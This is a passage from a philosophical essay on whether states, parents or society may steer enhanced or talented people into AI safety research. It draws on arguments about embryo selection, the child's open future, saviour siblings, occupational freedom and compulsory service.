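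The risk can be put in numbers. In the earlier invented example, 100 enhanced people became AI researchers, of whom ten chose safety. Suppose a state instead sends all 100 to one kind of work, and the chance that it picks safety is q. Let g be the good one safety researcher does, measured against the harm from one person in other AI work. The expected results are:

free choice = 10g − 90

state direction = 100qg − 100(1 − q)

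On average, direction does better than free choice if q, the chance that the state picks safety, is above 10%, whatever the value of g. This looks like an easy condition to meet, but under direction a single decision would settle what everyone does. If q were 30%, there would be a 70% chance that all 100 people worked on capabilities.

A government eager for more powerful AI might also draft the other 400 enhanced researchers in the example, who would have worked in different sciences. If g is 4, direction then does better than free choice only when q is above 18%. Direction becomes a worse bet because a government that chooses capabilities now adds 400 people to that work who would otherwise have done no harm.

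The programmes in this section give little reason to expect a high q. States usually train gifted people to gain an advantage over other states, and more powerful AI offers one. A defence minister helped to start the Soviet boarding schools, Talpiot aims to give Israel's armed forces better technology, and the Strong Base Plan includes smart technologies among its priorities. 光明日报 reported that when Chinese universities added places in 2026, Xi'an Jiaotong University directed many of its 360 towards AI and other strategic industries, and the University of Science and Technology Beijing put all of its 90 into fields such as AI, computing and chips.

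Governments have their own reason to want alignment research, since no ruler wants an AI system that ignores orders. This could raise q even in a dictatorship. But a ruler might settle for systems that obey well enough to be useful for war or surveillance. It could also be dangerous for researchers to say that the method was likely to fail with more capable systems.

Andrei Sakharov's life shows what a state can do to a scientist who changes his mind. He helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and received the country's highest honours. In 1968 he published an essay abroad that warned of nuclear war and called for intellectual freedom, and the authorities removed him from secret work. In 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, they sent him to live under police surveillance in the closed city of Gorky, where he stayed for almost seven years.

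## Whether parents may shape a child for a mission

Parents have much less power over an adult than a government does, but they make some choices before the child exists and many more before the child can object. Suppose a couple who fear advanced AI rank their embryos by predicted intelligence and give some weight to a score for altruism. When their daughter is old enough, they teach her why they think AI is dangerous. They raise her to believe that she owes the world a career in safety work, and they never tell her why they chose her embryo.

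Someone could accept one of these five acts and condemn another. Most of the philosophy on the subject is about genetic choices, but several of the best-known objections apply more strongly to how this couple raise their daughter than to their choice of embryo.

### An open future

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg described a child's right to an open future in 1980. One case he discussed was a 1972 US Supreme Court decision that allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Adults have rights that a small child cannot yet use, such as the freedom to choose a religion or a job. Feinberg argued that others must hold these rights in trust until the child grows up, and that people can violate the rights before the child is able to use them. For example, cutting off an infant's legs would violate its future right to walk down the street, even though it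 cannot walk yet.

*Genetic Dilemmas and the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Davis 1997) applied the idea to genetic counselling. Counsellors try not to influence their clients, but most were deeply troubled when deaf parents asked for help in having a deaf child. Davis argued that such requests set the parents' freedom against the freedom the child will have as an adult, not against the child's welfare, as it had seemed. A deaf child can have a very good life, but on Davis's view, parents who deliberately narrow a child's choices may do wrong even if the child turns out happy.

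In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), Millum argues that Feinberg did not prove that this right exists, though philosophers often cite him as if he had. Feinberg's example of cutting off an infant's legs reveals little about parents who leave a child with fewer careers to choose from, because the amputation injures the infant now and destroys a whole capacity. Respect for autonomy doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns what people decide at the time. If a man lends a friend his pen today, it makes no difference that he would refuse tomorrow. A small child has not yet made any career decision for parents to respect.

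If children had a right to as many options as possible, ordinary parents would violate it too. Millum imagines a mother who takes a better job in another city, where her musical son's new school offers no music lessons. She closes off some of his options, yet few people would say that she violates his rights. Most writers make a more modest claim, that parents must leave a child a reasonable range of options and the ability to choose among them. Millum finds this plausible but points out that it does not follow from Feinberg's argument and leaves open which options matter. In *No right to an open future*, he argues that whatever is sound in such claims rests on the child's interests and on other, uncontroversial rights.

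Selecting for intelligence easily passes the modest test because intelligence is useful in most careers, but some kinds of upbringing would fail it. A girl who spends every free hour on advanced mathematics may reach 18 with few other skills, even if nobody ever tells her she has a duty.

But parents who hope their daughter will become a safety researcher would mostly try to change what she wants, and Feinberg's right restricts that less. Adults have no right to have their preferences left alone. A car dealer may show a customer that a car suits his needs, though he may not trick him into buying it. Since the child's right is only an adult's right held in trust, Millum concludes that it cannot forbid parents to influence a child's values. Some methods are wrong for other reasons. Brainwashing damages the ability to decide, and an older child's judgement already deserves some respect. The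 couple may therefore explain the danger of AI to their daughter, but they may not frighten her until she cannot think about it clearly.

### The author of one's own life

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to genetic design in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), even when it would give a child more options. He thought people can treat one another as equals only if each can see themselves as the author of their own life. According to Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?*, he believed a genetic designer changes how another person's identity forms in an "asymmetrical and irrevocable" way.

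Pugh's *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* (2015) separates two arguments in Habermas's book. In one, parents choose a trait with some intention, which later becomes an expectation of the child. A girl can argue against piano lessons or refuse them, and perhaps win, but she cannot argue with a choice her parents made before her birth. Even if she rejects their plan, she still has the trait they chose. Habermas thought this would make her feel less free to refuse.

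The other argument concerns birth. Family and society shape everyone, so to feel like more than their product, a person needs to think of herself as having existed before that shaping began. Habermas believed that the natural accident of birth lets her do this. If other people's values had already shaped her genome, she could no longer do so or see herself as an equal member of the moral community.

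The usual reply is that nobody consents to their genes, which are left to chance if parents do not choose them. Parents also choose a child's language, school and religion without asking. Habermas anticipated the comparison with upbringing, and answered that a child can answer back to her parents as they raise her, but not to a choice they made about her genes. He could add that genes set by chance reflect nobody's plans for her. The reply still shows that lack of consent cannot be the whole objection. If Habermas is right, the wrong lies in an intention that the child cannot contest.

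Embryo selection fits his description less well than the genetic programming he had in mind. The parents only pick one of their embryos, and nobody edits its DNA, so the daughter's genome is still largely the result of chance.

Pugh also finds a tension in Habermas's argument about birth. He allowed genetic treatment of terrible diseases because we can presume that anyone would consent to it. But such treatment also replaces an accident with a decision, and ideas of health reflect people's values too. *How Liberal is (the Liberal Critique of) a Liberal Eugenics?* (Van Camp, 2014) objects that the argument against enhancement dehumanises enhanced people before they exist. If society regarded them as less than full authors of their lives, that belief might hurt them more than the selection did.

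The point about expectations still stands after these replies, but it hardly depends on genetics. A child conceived in the ordinary way whose parents told her every day that she must save the world would have far more to rebel against than one whose parents selected her for intelligence and then let her do as she liked.

### Gifts and mastery

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, rejects the argument from autonomy because no child chooses her own genes, whether or not someone else does. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), he objects to the attitude of parents who select traits. He thinks good parents accept their children as gifts and are open to qualities they did not choose. Parents who select traits are trying to master the mystery of birth, and Sandel thinks this spoils their relationship with the child even if the child comes to no harm. He also fears that people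 who saw talent as the result of good design would feel less solidarity with the less talented.

Sandel condemns some of the ways parents have always shaped their children, so pointing out that they have always done so does not answer his objection. He sees the same drive for control in fathers who plan a child's sporting career from infancy and in parents who spend years getting a child into a leading university.

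The philosopher Frances Kamm answered Sandel in 2005 by arguing that someone can want a good result without wanting mastery for its own sake. People may also look for particular qualities before they have anyone to love, and then love the actual person regardless. Someone searching for a partner does this, and so might a couple choosing among ten embryos.

The couple who fear AI could say that they want to prevent a catastrophe, not control their daughter. That is a better motive than prestige, but it may be harder to let go of. Parents who think millions of lives could depend on a girl's career have more reason to keep pushing her than parents who want her to go to Harvard. Sandel's objection would apply to this couple if their daughter became a florist and they couldn't be happy for her.

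### What liberals would have to require

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the coercive state eugenics of the past with "liberal eugenics", in which parents choose freely and according to many different values. Fox (2009), in *The Illiberality of Liberal Eugenics*, argues that liberal principles do not support leaving these decisions to parents. Liberal states already require parents to provide some things, such as basic education and health care, because these help a child to lead whatever life she later chooses. Some inherited traits, which Fox calls natural primary goods, do the same, such as resistance to disease and general cognitive functioning. Fox argues that if a genetic technique could supply these traits safely and effectively, the reasons for requiring schooling would also require the state to make the technique compulsory.

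Fox does not recommend compulsory enhancement. He thinks it so unacceptable that a theory that leads to it must be mistaken.

A liberal can reply that embryo selection differs from schooling. A law requiring selection would force women who could conceive naturally to take hormones and undergo surgery. It also would not help any particular child. A girl kept out of school misses an education she could have had, whereas parents who decline selection have a different child. Fox's argument is therefore stronger for gene editing, which might one day improve an embryo the parents already intend to implant.

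In *Does Individuality Save Eugenics?* (2013), Fox acknowledges an objection from Teun Dekker, who thinks the argument does not go far enough because it still lets parents choose traits that suit some ways of life and not others. Dekker argues that these parents would be imposing their own ideals on the next generation, which liberalism does not allow. His standard might permit choosing intelligence, which is useful for almost any plan. It would rule out an inborn tendency to worry about distant catastrophes, which might help a safety researcher but would make a mountaineer miserable.

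### Ability or values

A reader of another essay by Benson-Tilsen drew a similar line in an online discussion, arguing that parents may choose abilities but should leave values to chance. The reader imagined two versions of a mathematician called Jack who have the same values, but only one has enhanced abilities. The enhanced Jack would be grateful, and the other might envy him, but neither would feel that his values were in danger. The reader then imagined Sally, whose conservative parents choose genes for conformity and social anxiety so that she will keep the family's traditions. A version of Sally with an ordinary personality would be outraged to learn what they had done. The reader wanted to ban research into the genetics of personality.

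Benson-Tilsen asked why shaping a child's character through genes should be morally different from shaping it through parenting. He did not think leaving values to chance and evolution was neutral, and he added that bravery and willpower help with most life plans. The reader accepted this but said the worry was about preferences, such as a liking for mathematics. Benson-Tilsen agreed that parents should not micromanage preferences and that scientists probably shouldn't do research to make that possible. The reader still thought genes were more dangerous than upbringing, because people can escape indoctrination but cannot rewire their brains.

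Altruism is hard to place on either side of this line. The reader counted kindness among the traits that help in most lives and did not object to parents encouraging it. A willingness to give up one's happiness for strangers is different, because it mostly benefits the strangers. The question is less urgent for now because today's scores could hardly alter anyone's values.

The reader also noticed a problem with asking grown children whether their parents chose well. A very conformist Sally might never complain. Similarly, a woman whose parents had successfully made her devoted to safety work would probably approve of what they had done, so her approval would be little evidence that they chose well.

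### Saviour siblings

Parents have already selected embryos for someone else's benefit. Lisa and Jack Nash, an American couple, had a six-year-old daughter, Molly, with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease that threatened her life. In 2000 they had a son, Adam, after a laboratory tested their embryos to find one that was free of the disease and matched Molly's tissue type. Doctors gave Molly blood from Adam's umbilical cord, and the transplant worked. Children like Adam are known as saviour siblings.

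Critics said that the Nashes had used Adam as a means to an end. The charge draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. His rule allows us to treat someone as a means if we also treat them as an end. Sally Sheldon and Stephen Wilkinson, who defended the practice in 2004, pointed out that people have children to provide a playmate for an older child or to produce an heir. Few of us object if the parents also love the child for its own sake.

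Britain's fertility regulator at first let parents select an embryo to match a sick sibling only if the testing also benefited the new child. It allowed the Hashmi family to do so because the same test would spare the baby their son's inherited blood disease. In 2002 it refused the Whitakers because their son's illness was probably not inherited, so the test would not have benefited the baby. They went to a clinic in Chicago and had a matching son in 2003. The regulator dropped this requirement in 2004.

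These cases give some support to the couple who fear AI. Parents can hope that a child will help others and still love her. The couple's position is better than the Nashes' in one respect, because their daughter can use her intelligence for her own purposes, whereas Adam had no use for a tissue type that matched his sister's.

The comparison fails when the parents expect something from her as an adult. Adam gave his cord blood at birth and lost nothing by it. Safety work might take up decades of her life, so her situation would be closer to that of a saviour sibling whose parents expected him to go on donating bone marrow and eventually a kidney. Since 2008, British law has allowed embryo selection to provide cord blood, bone marrow or other tissue, but not a whole organ.

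The Nashes could also be much more confident of success. A laboratory could tell them whether an embryo matched, but no test can identify a future safety researcher. In the invented example used earlier, only ten of 10,000 enhanced people go into safety work, so parents who selected an embryo only for that purpose would be disappointed 999 times out of 1,000. Molly also needed a close match, which very few people could provide, whereas humanity may need more safety researchers but does not need this particular girl to become one.

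### A child who would not otherwise have existed

The couple can also defend their choice of embryo by arguing that if they had implanted another, they would have had a different child and their daughter would never have existed. An act usually harms a person by making her worse off than she would otherwise have been. So if their daughter's life is worth living, it is hard to say that their choice harmed her. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, called this puzzle the non-identity problem and explored it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

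This applies to altruism as much as to intelligence. If she wishes that other people's suffering troubled her less, she cannot say that she would have been happier if her parents had ignored the altruism score, because one of her potential siblings would have lived instead. Gene editing is different, because the embryo would probably have become the same person without it.

By the same reasoning, the parents cannot present her intelligence as a favour that she must repay. If choosing her embryo did not make her worse off, it did not make her cleverer either, because there was never a less intelligent version of her for them to improve.

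Many philosophers think an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. In 1986, James Woodward imagined an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane then crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still wronged him. Habermas could likewise say that a designer wrongs a child by claiming an authority over her that no equal should have. Gregory Kavka had made the same point in 1982 with the example of a rich man who pays a couple to conceive a child as his slave. The child would not otherwise exist and might even have a life worth living, but the bargain would still be deeply wrong.

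Kavka's example also helps explain why the non-identity reply does not cover upbringing. Once the child is born, the same child could grow up free, and slavery makes that child's life worse. The couple's daughter, too, will exist whether or not they burden her with a mission. If the mission makes her miserable, she would have been better off without it. Having her only because of the plan would not excuse them, since they could have dropped it on the day she was born.

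### Choosing a child who will help others

Parfit thought that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life, even when nobody is harmed. Julian Savulescu used similar reasoning in 2001 to argue that parents have a moral reason to select the child who can expect the best life, a principle he called procreative beneficence. In *Procreative Altruism* (2013), Thomas Douglas and Katrien Devolder added that parents have significant moral reason to select the child who can be expected to do the most for other people's well-being, or the least to reduce it.

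The idea needs only a few assumptions. We have some reason to help others when it takes little sacrifice, and the choice between embryos can affect many people besides the child. A couple who are already choosing between embryos can take those people into account with almost no extra effort. A serious disadvantage to the child could outweigh their reason to do so.

Procreative altruism does not always favour intelligence. If most enhanced AI researchers chose capabilities work, as in the earlier example, they could do more harm than good as a group. The good done by enhanced doctors and other scientists might outweigh this. But a couple who believed that most AI work was dangerous would have to consider that they might be choosing a more effective capabilities researcher.

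A trait that benefits humanity could also burden the child. Benson-Tilsen discusses a possible example in *The vision of Bill Thurston*. Thurston, one of the great geometers, was born with a squint that left him without depth perception. A fellow mathematician wondered whether it had helped him see shapes that nobody else could. Thurston disagreed, and credited his decision as a small boy to practise visualising things every day. Benson-Tilsen tells the story to make people hesitate before they ask governments to ban particular traits, and does not suggest selecting for impairments. One reader replied that even if the squint had helped Thurston, his insights might not make up for the trouble squints cause the more than 1% of children who have them.

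If good results are the reason for selection, it is not obvious that parents should have the final say. They may care more about their own child than about humanity, and an official might choose better. In *A not so new eugenics*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow notes that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can easily justify enhancement. He sees a tension between justifying enhancement this way and leaving the choice to parents.

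In *The principle of genomic liberty*, Benson-Tilsen accepts both procreative beneficence and procreative altruism as moral principles but opposes making either a legal duty. Because people disagree about what makes a life good, he would give parents a right against the state to choose their children's genomes. He allows exceptions, such as for choices that are clearly very unsafe or extremely harmful to other citizens.

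"Altruistic liberty" would more strongly protect well-informed choices that a reasonable person would agree are meant to give the child a life that helps others. Benson-Tilsen's example is a choice intended to make a child more likely to contribute to important scientific advances, which would include this couple's choice. Parents would have an even stronger right to refuse the technology altogether.

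In Benson-Tilsen's view, the state has no such right, and compulsory use of the technology would be an egregious violation of genomic liberty. If a government produced children itself, he would let international bodies restrict it as much as they liked, for instance to stop it from making "supersoldiers". He would also accept a ban on making children so obedient that they could say only what they had been told to say, because his principle relies on children growing up and reporting whether their parents chose well.

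Altruistic liberty does not favour safety work over other causes. A couple who believed that faster AI progress would cure most diseases could claim the same protection for selecting a future capabilities researcher. Under the principle, relatives, doctors and professional bodies can still disapprove of the parents' choice.

### The five acts

Few of these philosophers discussed the couple's exact acts, so many of the entries below are inferences from their principles.

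| Position | Selecting for intelligence | Selecting for altruism | Teaching about AI risk | Teaching that she owes the work | Hiding the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open future, modest version | Allows | Allows | Allows | Objects if it weakens her judgement | Objects |
| Habermas | Objects | Objects | Allows | Objects if she cannot argue back | Objects |
| Sandel | Objects | Objects | Allows | Objects | No clear view |
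| Liberal theory as Fox sees it | Requires, if safe and effective | Leaves to parents | Leaves to parents | Leaves to parents, short of abuse | No clear view |
| Never merely a means | Allows if they also love her for herself | Allows if they also love her for herself | Allows | Objects | Objects |
| Procreative altruism | Depends on what she is likely to do | Favours | Does not cover | Does not cover | Does not cover |
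| Genomic liberty | Protects | Protects | Does not cover | Does not cover | Conflicts with its reliance on her testimony |

The case against selecting an embryo for intelligence is weak if the parents would be content with whatever career the child chose. Habermas and Sandel mainly fear what parents will expect, and parents can choose an embryo without expecting anything in particular. Selecting for ordinary kindness is defensible for similar reasons. Using a future genetic score to select for a trait that made a child likely to sacrifice her own happiness would be much harder to justify.

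No position forbids teaching the child about AI risk, and it is hard to blame parents for mentioning a danger they sincerely believe in. But they should wait until she can understand it without being terrified. They should also give her the best arguments on the other side and let her get to know people who disagree with them. She must be able to reject their view without losing their affection.

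Telling her that she owes the world this work is the hardest of the five to defend. She never agreed to the obligation, and nobody could tell her when she had met it. If the parents believe that all gifted people have a duty to work on urgent problems, they can say so as an opinion she is free to dispute. But they have no good argument that the way they chose her embryo gives her a special duty.

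The case for hiding the reason is stronger than the table suggests. A girl who doesn't know her parents selected her for a purpose cannot feel the burden Habermas described. Doron Blake, the best-known child of the Repository for Germinal Choice, might have been happier if nobody had told him or the public about his origins. But parents who keep the secret may still treat their daughter according to their plan, and if she gives up mathematics, she won't understand why they are so disappointed.

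She may also find out. Families who used donated sperm once kept similar secrets, often on medical advice. Vasanti Jadva and colleagues (2009) surveyed 165 people conceived this way and found that those who learned the truth as adults were more likely to feel angry or shocked than those who learned it as children. The participants came from a registry for people looking for genetic relatives, so they may not have been typical. Benson-Tilsen thinks parents must tell a child about their genetic choices, so that she can protest if she dislikes them. If the couple tell her early, they can also tell her she is free to ignore their hopes. She will find that harder to believe if she first learns of them at 25, from an old clinic report.

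## What may be asked of talented adults

Suppose the couple's daughter is now 25. She could become an outstanding alignment researcher, but she would rather compose music. Her parents no longer have authority over her, but they, a teacher or a government minister might still think that someone with her gifts ought to use them for other people. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such a duty exists and who may enforce it, usually with a doctor as their example.

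### How much a gifted person owes

Kant thought that we all have a duty to develop our talents and to help others, but that we have a lot of room to decide how. The philosopher Peter Singer made a stronger demand in 1972: if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance, we ought to do it. Few people would dispute this about a child drowning in a shallow pond, but as a rule for choosing a career, it could take up a gifted person's whole life, because there is nearly always more she could prevent.

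Karl Marx's slogan "from each according to their ability" raises the same problem. In *Productive Justice*, an encyclopedia article about the work a just society needs, Berkey (2026) calls it implausible that people must do as much as they can of the most useful work open to them. A more reasonable duty would be to do a fair share of work and direct it where others need it most.

The political theorist Joseph Carens suggested in 1981 that people can find the most useful work by looking at what jobs pay. Berkey notes the objection that this overlooks valuable unpaid work, such as caring for relatives. Following pay would also lead the mathematician to an AI company, which might pay her several times as much as a safety institute. Her salary would reflect what the company expected to gain from her work, but not any harm it did to everybody else.

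### The slavery of the talented

In 1981 the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined the survivors of a shipwreck dividing up a desert island. Each gets the same number of clamshells and uses them to bid for land and other resources. Brown (2010), in *The Slavery of the Not So Talented*, explains that Dworkin did not want them to bid for one another's talents as well, because this would lead to what he called the slavery of the talented. Adrian could be a superb farmer, so others would pay a great deal for the right to his labour. He could outbid them, but only by spending a large part of his clamshells on his own time. If he then wrote mediocre poetry instead of farming, he would be poorer than neighbours without his gift.

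Dworkin proposed taxing what people actually earn, at rates that rise with income. Suppose a mathematician could earn $1 million a year at an AI company but earns $40,000 as a composer. A 40% tax on her potential income would be $400,000, so she would have to take the company's job even though nobody had ordered her to. Under Dworkin's scheme, she would pay tax only on the $40,000. The difference matters for enhanced people because a government could use an embryo's score to estimate potential earnings from birth, however poor the estimate.

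Other egalitarians doubt that Dworkin solved the problem. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) denies that the auction would enslave the talented in particular. *Can liberal egalitarians protect the occupational freedom of the economically talented?* concludes that neither Dworkin's arguments nor those of the liberal philosopher John Rawls rule out taxes that force talented people into certain jobs.

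Brown objects that Dworkin protects gifted people better than everyone else. Under Dworkin's plan, help for people on low incomes depends on what they could earn. Someone who could earn far more than the guaranteed income can choose an easier job and still live decently. Someone who could only just earn that much must work as hard as they can in whichever job pays it. Casal (2016), in *Mill, Rawls and Cohen on Incentives and Occupational Freedom*, also proposes doing more for people with few options. The mathematician already has more choice than most people, which is a reason to expect something of her but hardly justifies taking that choice away.

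### The doctor who would rather garden

G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher at Oxford, thought egalitarians could ask a lot of gifted people without forcing them. Lang (2016), in *Rawlsian Incentives and the Freedom Objection*, retells Cohen's main example with a woman called Sarah. Her first choice is to be a doctor on £50,000 a year. Her second is to be a gardener on £20,000, the salary that would make her equal to others, and her last is to be a doctor on £20,000. As a doctor she would do far more good, and even on the lower salary she would enjoy her work more than most people enjoy theirs.

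Cohen wanted equality, free choice of occupation and efficiency, which here means making some people better off whenever that leaves nobody worse off. Each of the obvious arrangements lacks one of the three.

| Arrangement | Equal | Efficient | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah gardens for £20,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sarah works as a doctor for £50,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The state makes her work as a doctor for £20,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
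| She chooses to work as a doctor for £20,000 because she thinks it right | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to Cohen |

Cohen thought that Sarah would act wrongly if she refused to work as a doctor for £20,000, but that the state had no right to compel her. If she accepts out of conviction, she loses no freedom. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude, the Scalpel or the Hoe* (2009) compares her to someone who believes in helping old ladies across the road and does not become less free when one needs help.

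Lang doubts that conviction is enough. He imagines Chloe, a kidnap victim who has come to believe that her captors ought to hold her. She is following her own moral beliefs, but she is still a prisoner. Lang does not put Sarah in Chloe's position, but a woman whose parents taught her from early childhood that she owed the world a career in safety work might be uncomfortably close to it.

*Occupational Choice and the Egalitarian Ethos* (Casal 2013) argues that shared moral expectations can threaten a person's autonomy even when no law enforces them. Casal draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of worthwhile options. If everyone Sarah respects thinks that only medicine is good enough for her, the law still allows her to be a gardener, but she may not be able to do it with a clear conscience. An enhanced person who grew up in a close community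 worried about AI could face the same pressure. Casal would keep some shared expectations about useful work but revise them to respect this autonomy.

Cohen gave several reasons for not forcing Sarah. People would hide their talents, and officials would know too little to assign jobs well. Workers afraid of punishment would find it hard to act from a sense of justice. The state would also have to pry into what pleases and bores each person.

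Lang replies that people can obey a law because they agree with it, as most of us do with the law against murder. He adds that Cohen saw nothing wrong in principle with a fully just state allocating jobs by law, as long as it did not use force. Lang asks why the state shouldn't enforce such a law, if it were just, once people stopped complying. Fabre (2010) argues in *Distributive Justice and Freedom* that Cohen's case against forced work fails, particularly because Cohen accepted compulsory taxes.

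Otsuka (2008), in *Freedom of occupational choice*, offers a better reason to allow taxes but not forced jobs. Cohen's worry about prying would disappear if everyone's preferences were already on record, yet most of us would still object to the state ordering Sarah into medicine. Otsuka appeals instead to self-ownership, a person's right to control her own body and labour. Nozick used the same idea to condemn redistributive taxes, but Otsuka thinks it is compatible with progressive taxation. On this view, the state may tax the composer's royalties to pay for alignment research but may not make her do the research.

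### The mathematician who would rather compose

The mathematician might have the same preferences as Sarah, but with alignment research in place of medicine and music in place of gardening. If £50,000 would change her mind, a safety institute could pay it, since Britain's AI Security Institute already advertises higher salaries. But Berkey points out that sometimes no amount of money is enough. If she would refuse every offer, other people could only appeal to her conscience or force her.

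Someone appealing to Sarah's conscience could cite enormous stakes. If her research lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed 8 billion people by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average, far more than most doctors could hope to save. A reduction of one in a billion would save eight. Her research might also help AI companies build more powerful systems sooner, and so do more harm than good. Nobody can tell her which of these outcomes to expect, but she knows that her patients exist and that medicine can help them.

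Cohen also allowed people to give some extra weight to their own interests, so that each of us could remain "something other than an engine for the welfare of other people". Sarah likes medicine well enough, but a person who cares about little besides music might be miserable in a research institute. The mathematician should take the argument for safety work seriously, and she could give some of her time or income to that work. But it is much harder to show that she would wrong anyone by composing than to show that Sarah would wrong patients who have no other doctor by not treating them.

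### Compulsory service

In 2012 the philosopher Lucas Stanczyk argued that even people who do not want equal incomes face a similar problem. As Berkey explains, Stanczyk considered three popular beliefs:

- Nobody acts unjustly by choosing any legal job.
- The state may not force people into jobs, except to protect basic liberties, as in a war.
- Justice requires a society to provide things such as basic medical care.

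Suppose no doctor will work in a poor region. If no doctor has a duty to go and the state has no right to send one, it is hard to say who has treated the patients unjustly. Higher pay may not solve the problem, because a poor country cannot match foreign salaries and a rich country may have more urgent uses for the money.

Stanczyk rejected a complete ban on compulsion. He thought that, if a state shared the burden fairly, it could require people to work for a time in a neglected area in return for medical training, and could restrict their right to emigrate. He denied that this would violate freedom of occupation, because people who objected "could simply choose a different profession".

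Berkey's objection starts from that freedom to avoid medicine. Suppose a country needs 1,000 new doctors a year and trains that many, but too few will work in poor regions. It introduces two years of compulsory service, and 200 would-be doctors choose other careers. Even if all the remaining 800 serve where the government sends them, some patients will still go without care. The state could make up the shortage only by forcing people into medical school, which almost everyone would reject. Berkey prefers to say that some people have a duty to volunteer, because a need urgent enough to justify forcing them should also be enough to create that duty.

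A government could adapt Stanczyk's proposal by requiring everyone who accepts a publicly funded doctorate in machine learning to spend two years at a safety institute. But this would not affect the woman who wants to compose, because she could study music. It would apply to people who already liked machine learning, and might drive some of them abroad or into other fields. A law that applied only to enhanced people would fail Stanczyk's test of fairness, since it would spare equally able people whose parents had conceived them naturally.

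### Three supposed debts

None of these arguments depends on where a person's ability came from. Egalitarians such as Cohen think nobody deserves credit for natural talent, and this applies equally to a gifted child conceived by chance and one chosen from ten embryos. If an enhanced mathematician and an unenhanced one have the same ability and opportunities, they have the same duty to help. Anyone who claims that the enhanced one owes more would have to identify a special debt.

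Her parents might say that they paid for her, but people do not normally owe anything for purchases that others made before they existed. The philosopher Jane English argued in 1979 that grown children owe their parents nothing for past sacrifices, because the parents made them freely and the children had not asked for them. In English's view, children should help their parents out of love or friendship, if the relationship still has any. Even if the daughter did owe her parents for the screening, the debt would be to them and not to humanity. If they spent $50,000 in 2027, she would owe about $105,000 by 2052 at 3% interest, which she could repay without giving up her career.

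The claim on talented adults is somewhat stronger if the public paid for their advantages, through free embryo selection or good schools. Defenders of compulsory service for doctors argue that a government may expect a return on expensive training, and that people who benefit from a society should contribute to it. But other citizens also benefit from public spending, and they contribute by paying taxes and obeying the law. A service obligation is easier to defend when an adult agreed to it in exchange for training, which a newborn cannot do.

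Enhanced people may also owe more if they come from rich families, as many will at today's prices. Berkey suggests that in an unjust society, people with unfair advantages may have to do more of the necessary work than they usually do. This would apply equally to rich classmates who aren't enhanced, and it would not be a reason to choose AI safety over other urgent work.

The remaining ground, that somebody created her to do this work, does not bind her. If it did, a couple who had a child to speed up AI development would give that child a duty to do capabilities work, and two parents with opposite hopes would give the same child incompatible duties. Benson-Tilsen's *The principle of genomic liberty* does not support such a duty either, because it protects the parents' choice from the state but gives them no claim on the grown child.

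### The argument from emergency

The most serious argument for forcing talented adults into AI safety work is that the danger may be great enough to override ordinary rights. Even the ban on forced jobs that Stanczyk examined exempts military conscription. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also end all liberties, so people who expect one might think the exemption should extend to alignment research.

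Supporters of conscription in the Second World War could point to hostile armies and a need for more soldiers than would volunteer. Governments usually called up whole age groups or drew lots, and they expected the service to end with the war. Britain also used a lottery for civilian work. From December 1943, Ernest Bevin, the minister of labour, sent about one in ten newly conscripted men to coal mines, chosen by the last digit of their registration number. Many of these "Bevin Boys" hated the work, but everyone knew why the coal was needed and could see whether the men were producing it.

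The United States has also drafted people for a particular skill. In September 1950, three months after the Korean War began, Congress allowed the government to call up doctors and dentists, some of them in their forties. The first to be called were men whom the government had trained during the Second World War, or had excused from fighting so that they could study, and who had then served for less than 90 days. Supporters could therefore appeal to a wartime need and to a public benefit that these men had accepted as adults. The army also wanted them to practise a profession they had already chosen.

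Alignment research does not meet these conditions today. Leading AI scientists disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and when it might happen. Even people who expect one cannot say how many researchers would prevent it, or when a draft could safely end. Benson-Tilsen, who is deeply worried about the danger, thinks that adding resources to alignment "basically doesn't help at the moment". There is also no shortage of volunteers, since MATS turns away most of its applicants. The field may lack people of exceptional ability, but a government would struggle to justify drafting a reluctant composer while the field had no places for many people who wanted to join.

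The debate about doctors who emigrate shows how much the case for compulsory service depends on forecasts. According to *Productive justice and compulsory service* (2016), the philosopher Gillian Brock's argument for restricting doctors' departure rests on three factual claims: that emigration worsens deprivation, that its benefits don't make up for this, and that compulsory service would help. Drafting people into alignment research would require similar claims. It would have to be true that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe without more research, that the draft would reduce this risk, and that the benefit would exceed the loss to the recruits and the fields they would otherwise work in. Someone who gave each claim an independent 70% chance of being true would give all three together only a 34% chance.

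A supporter could answer that 34% is enough when everyone's life is at stake. Fabre similarly argues, about forced work in general, that the state may act on rough knowledge because the people who need help stand to lose more than the worker. High stakes do strengthen the argument, but they don't show which kind of work it supports. A government that expected AI to cure most diseases, or feared that a rival would build it first, could use the same reasoning to draft mathematicians into capabilities work.

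The word "emergency" can also cover a wide range of situations. The philosopher Michael Blake allows states to suspend liberties only in emergencies, but *What is wrong with the emergency justification of compulsory medical service?* criticises him for leaving the idea vague. It concludes that a poor society may sometimes delay doctors' emigration for a limited time even without an emergency. Brief conscription might be defensible for AI too, if a particular system were out of control and the engineers who understood it refused to help shut it down. That would resemble calling people out to fight a flood and would be over in days or weeks, whereas solving alignment could take an entire career.

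### What the law allows

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) recognises everyone's right to earn a living by work they freely choose or accept. More than 170 countries have joined it, but the United States has signed it without ratifying it. Governments may limit the right only by law, in ways compatible with its nature, and solely to promote the general welfare in a democratic society.

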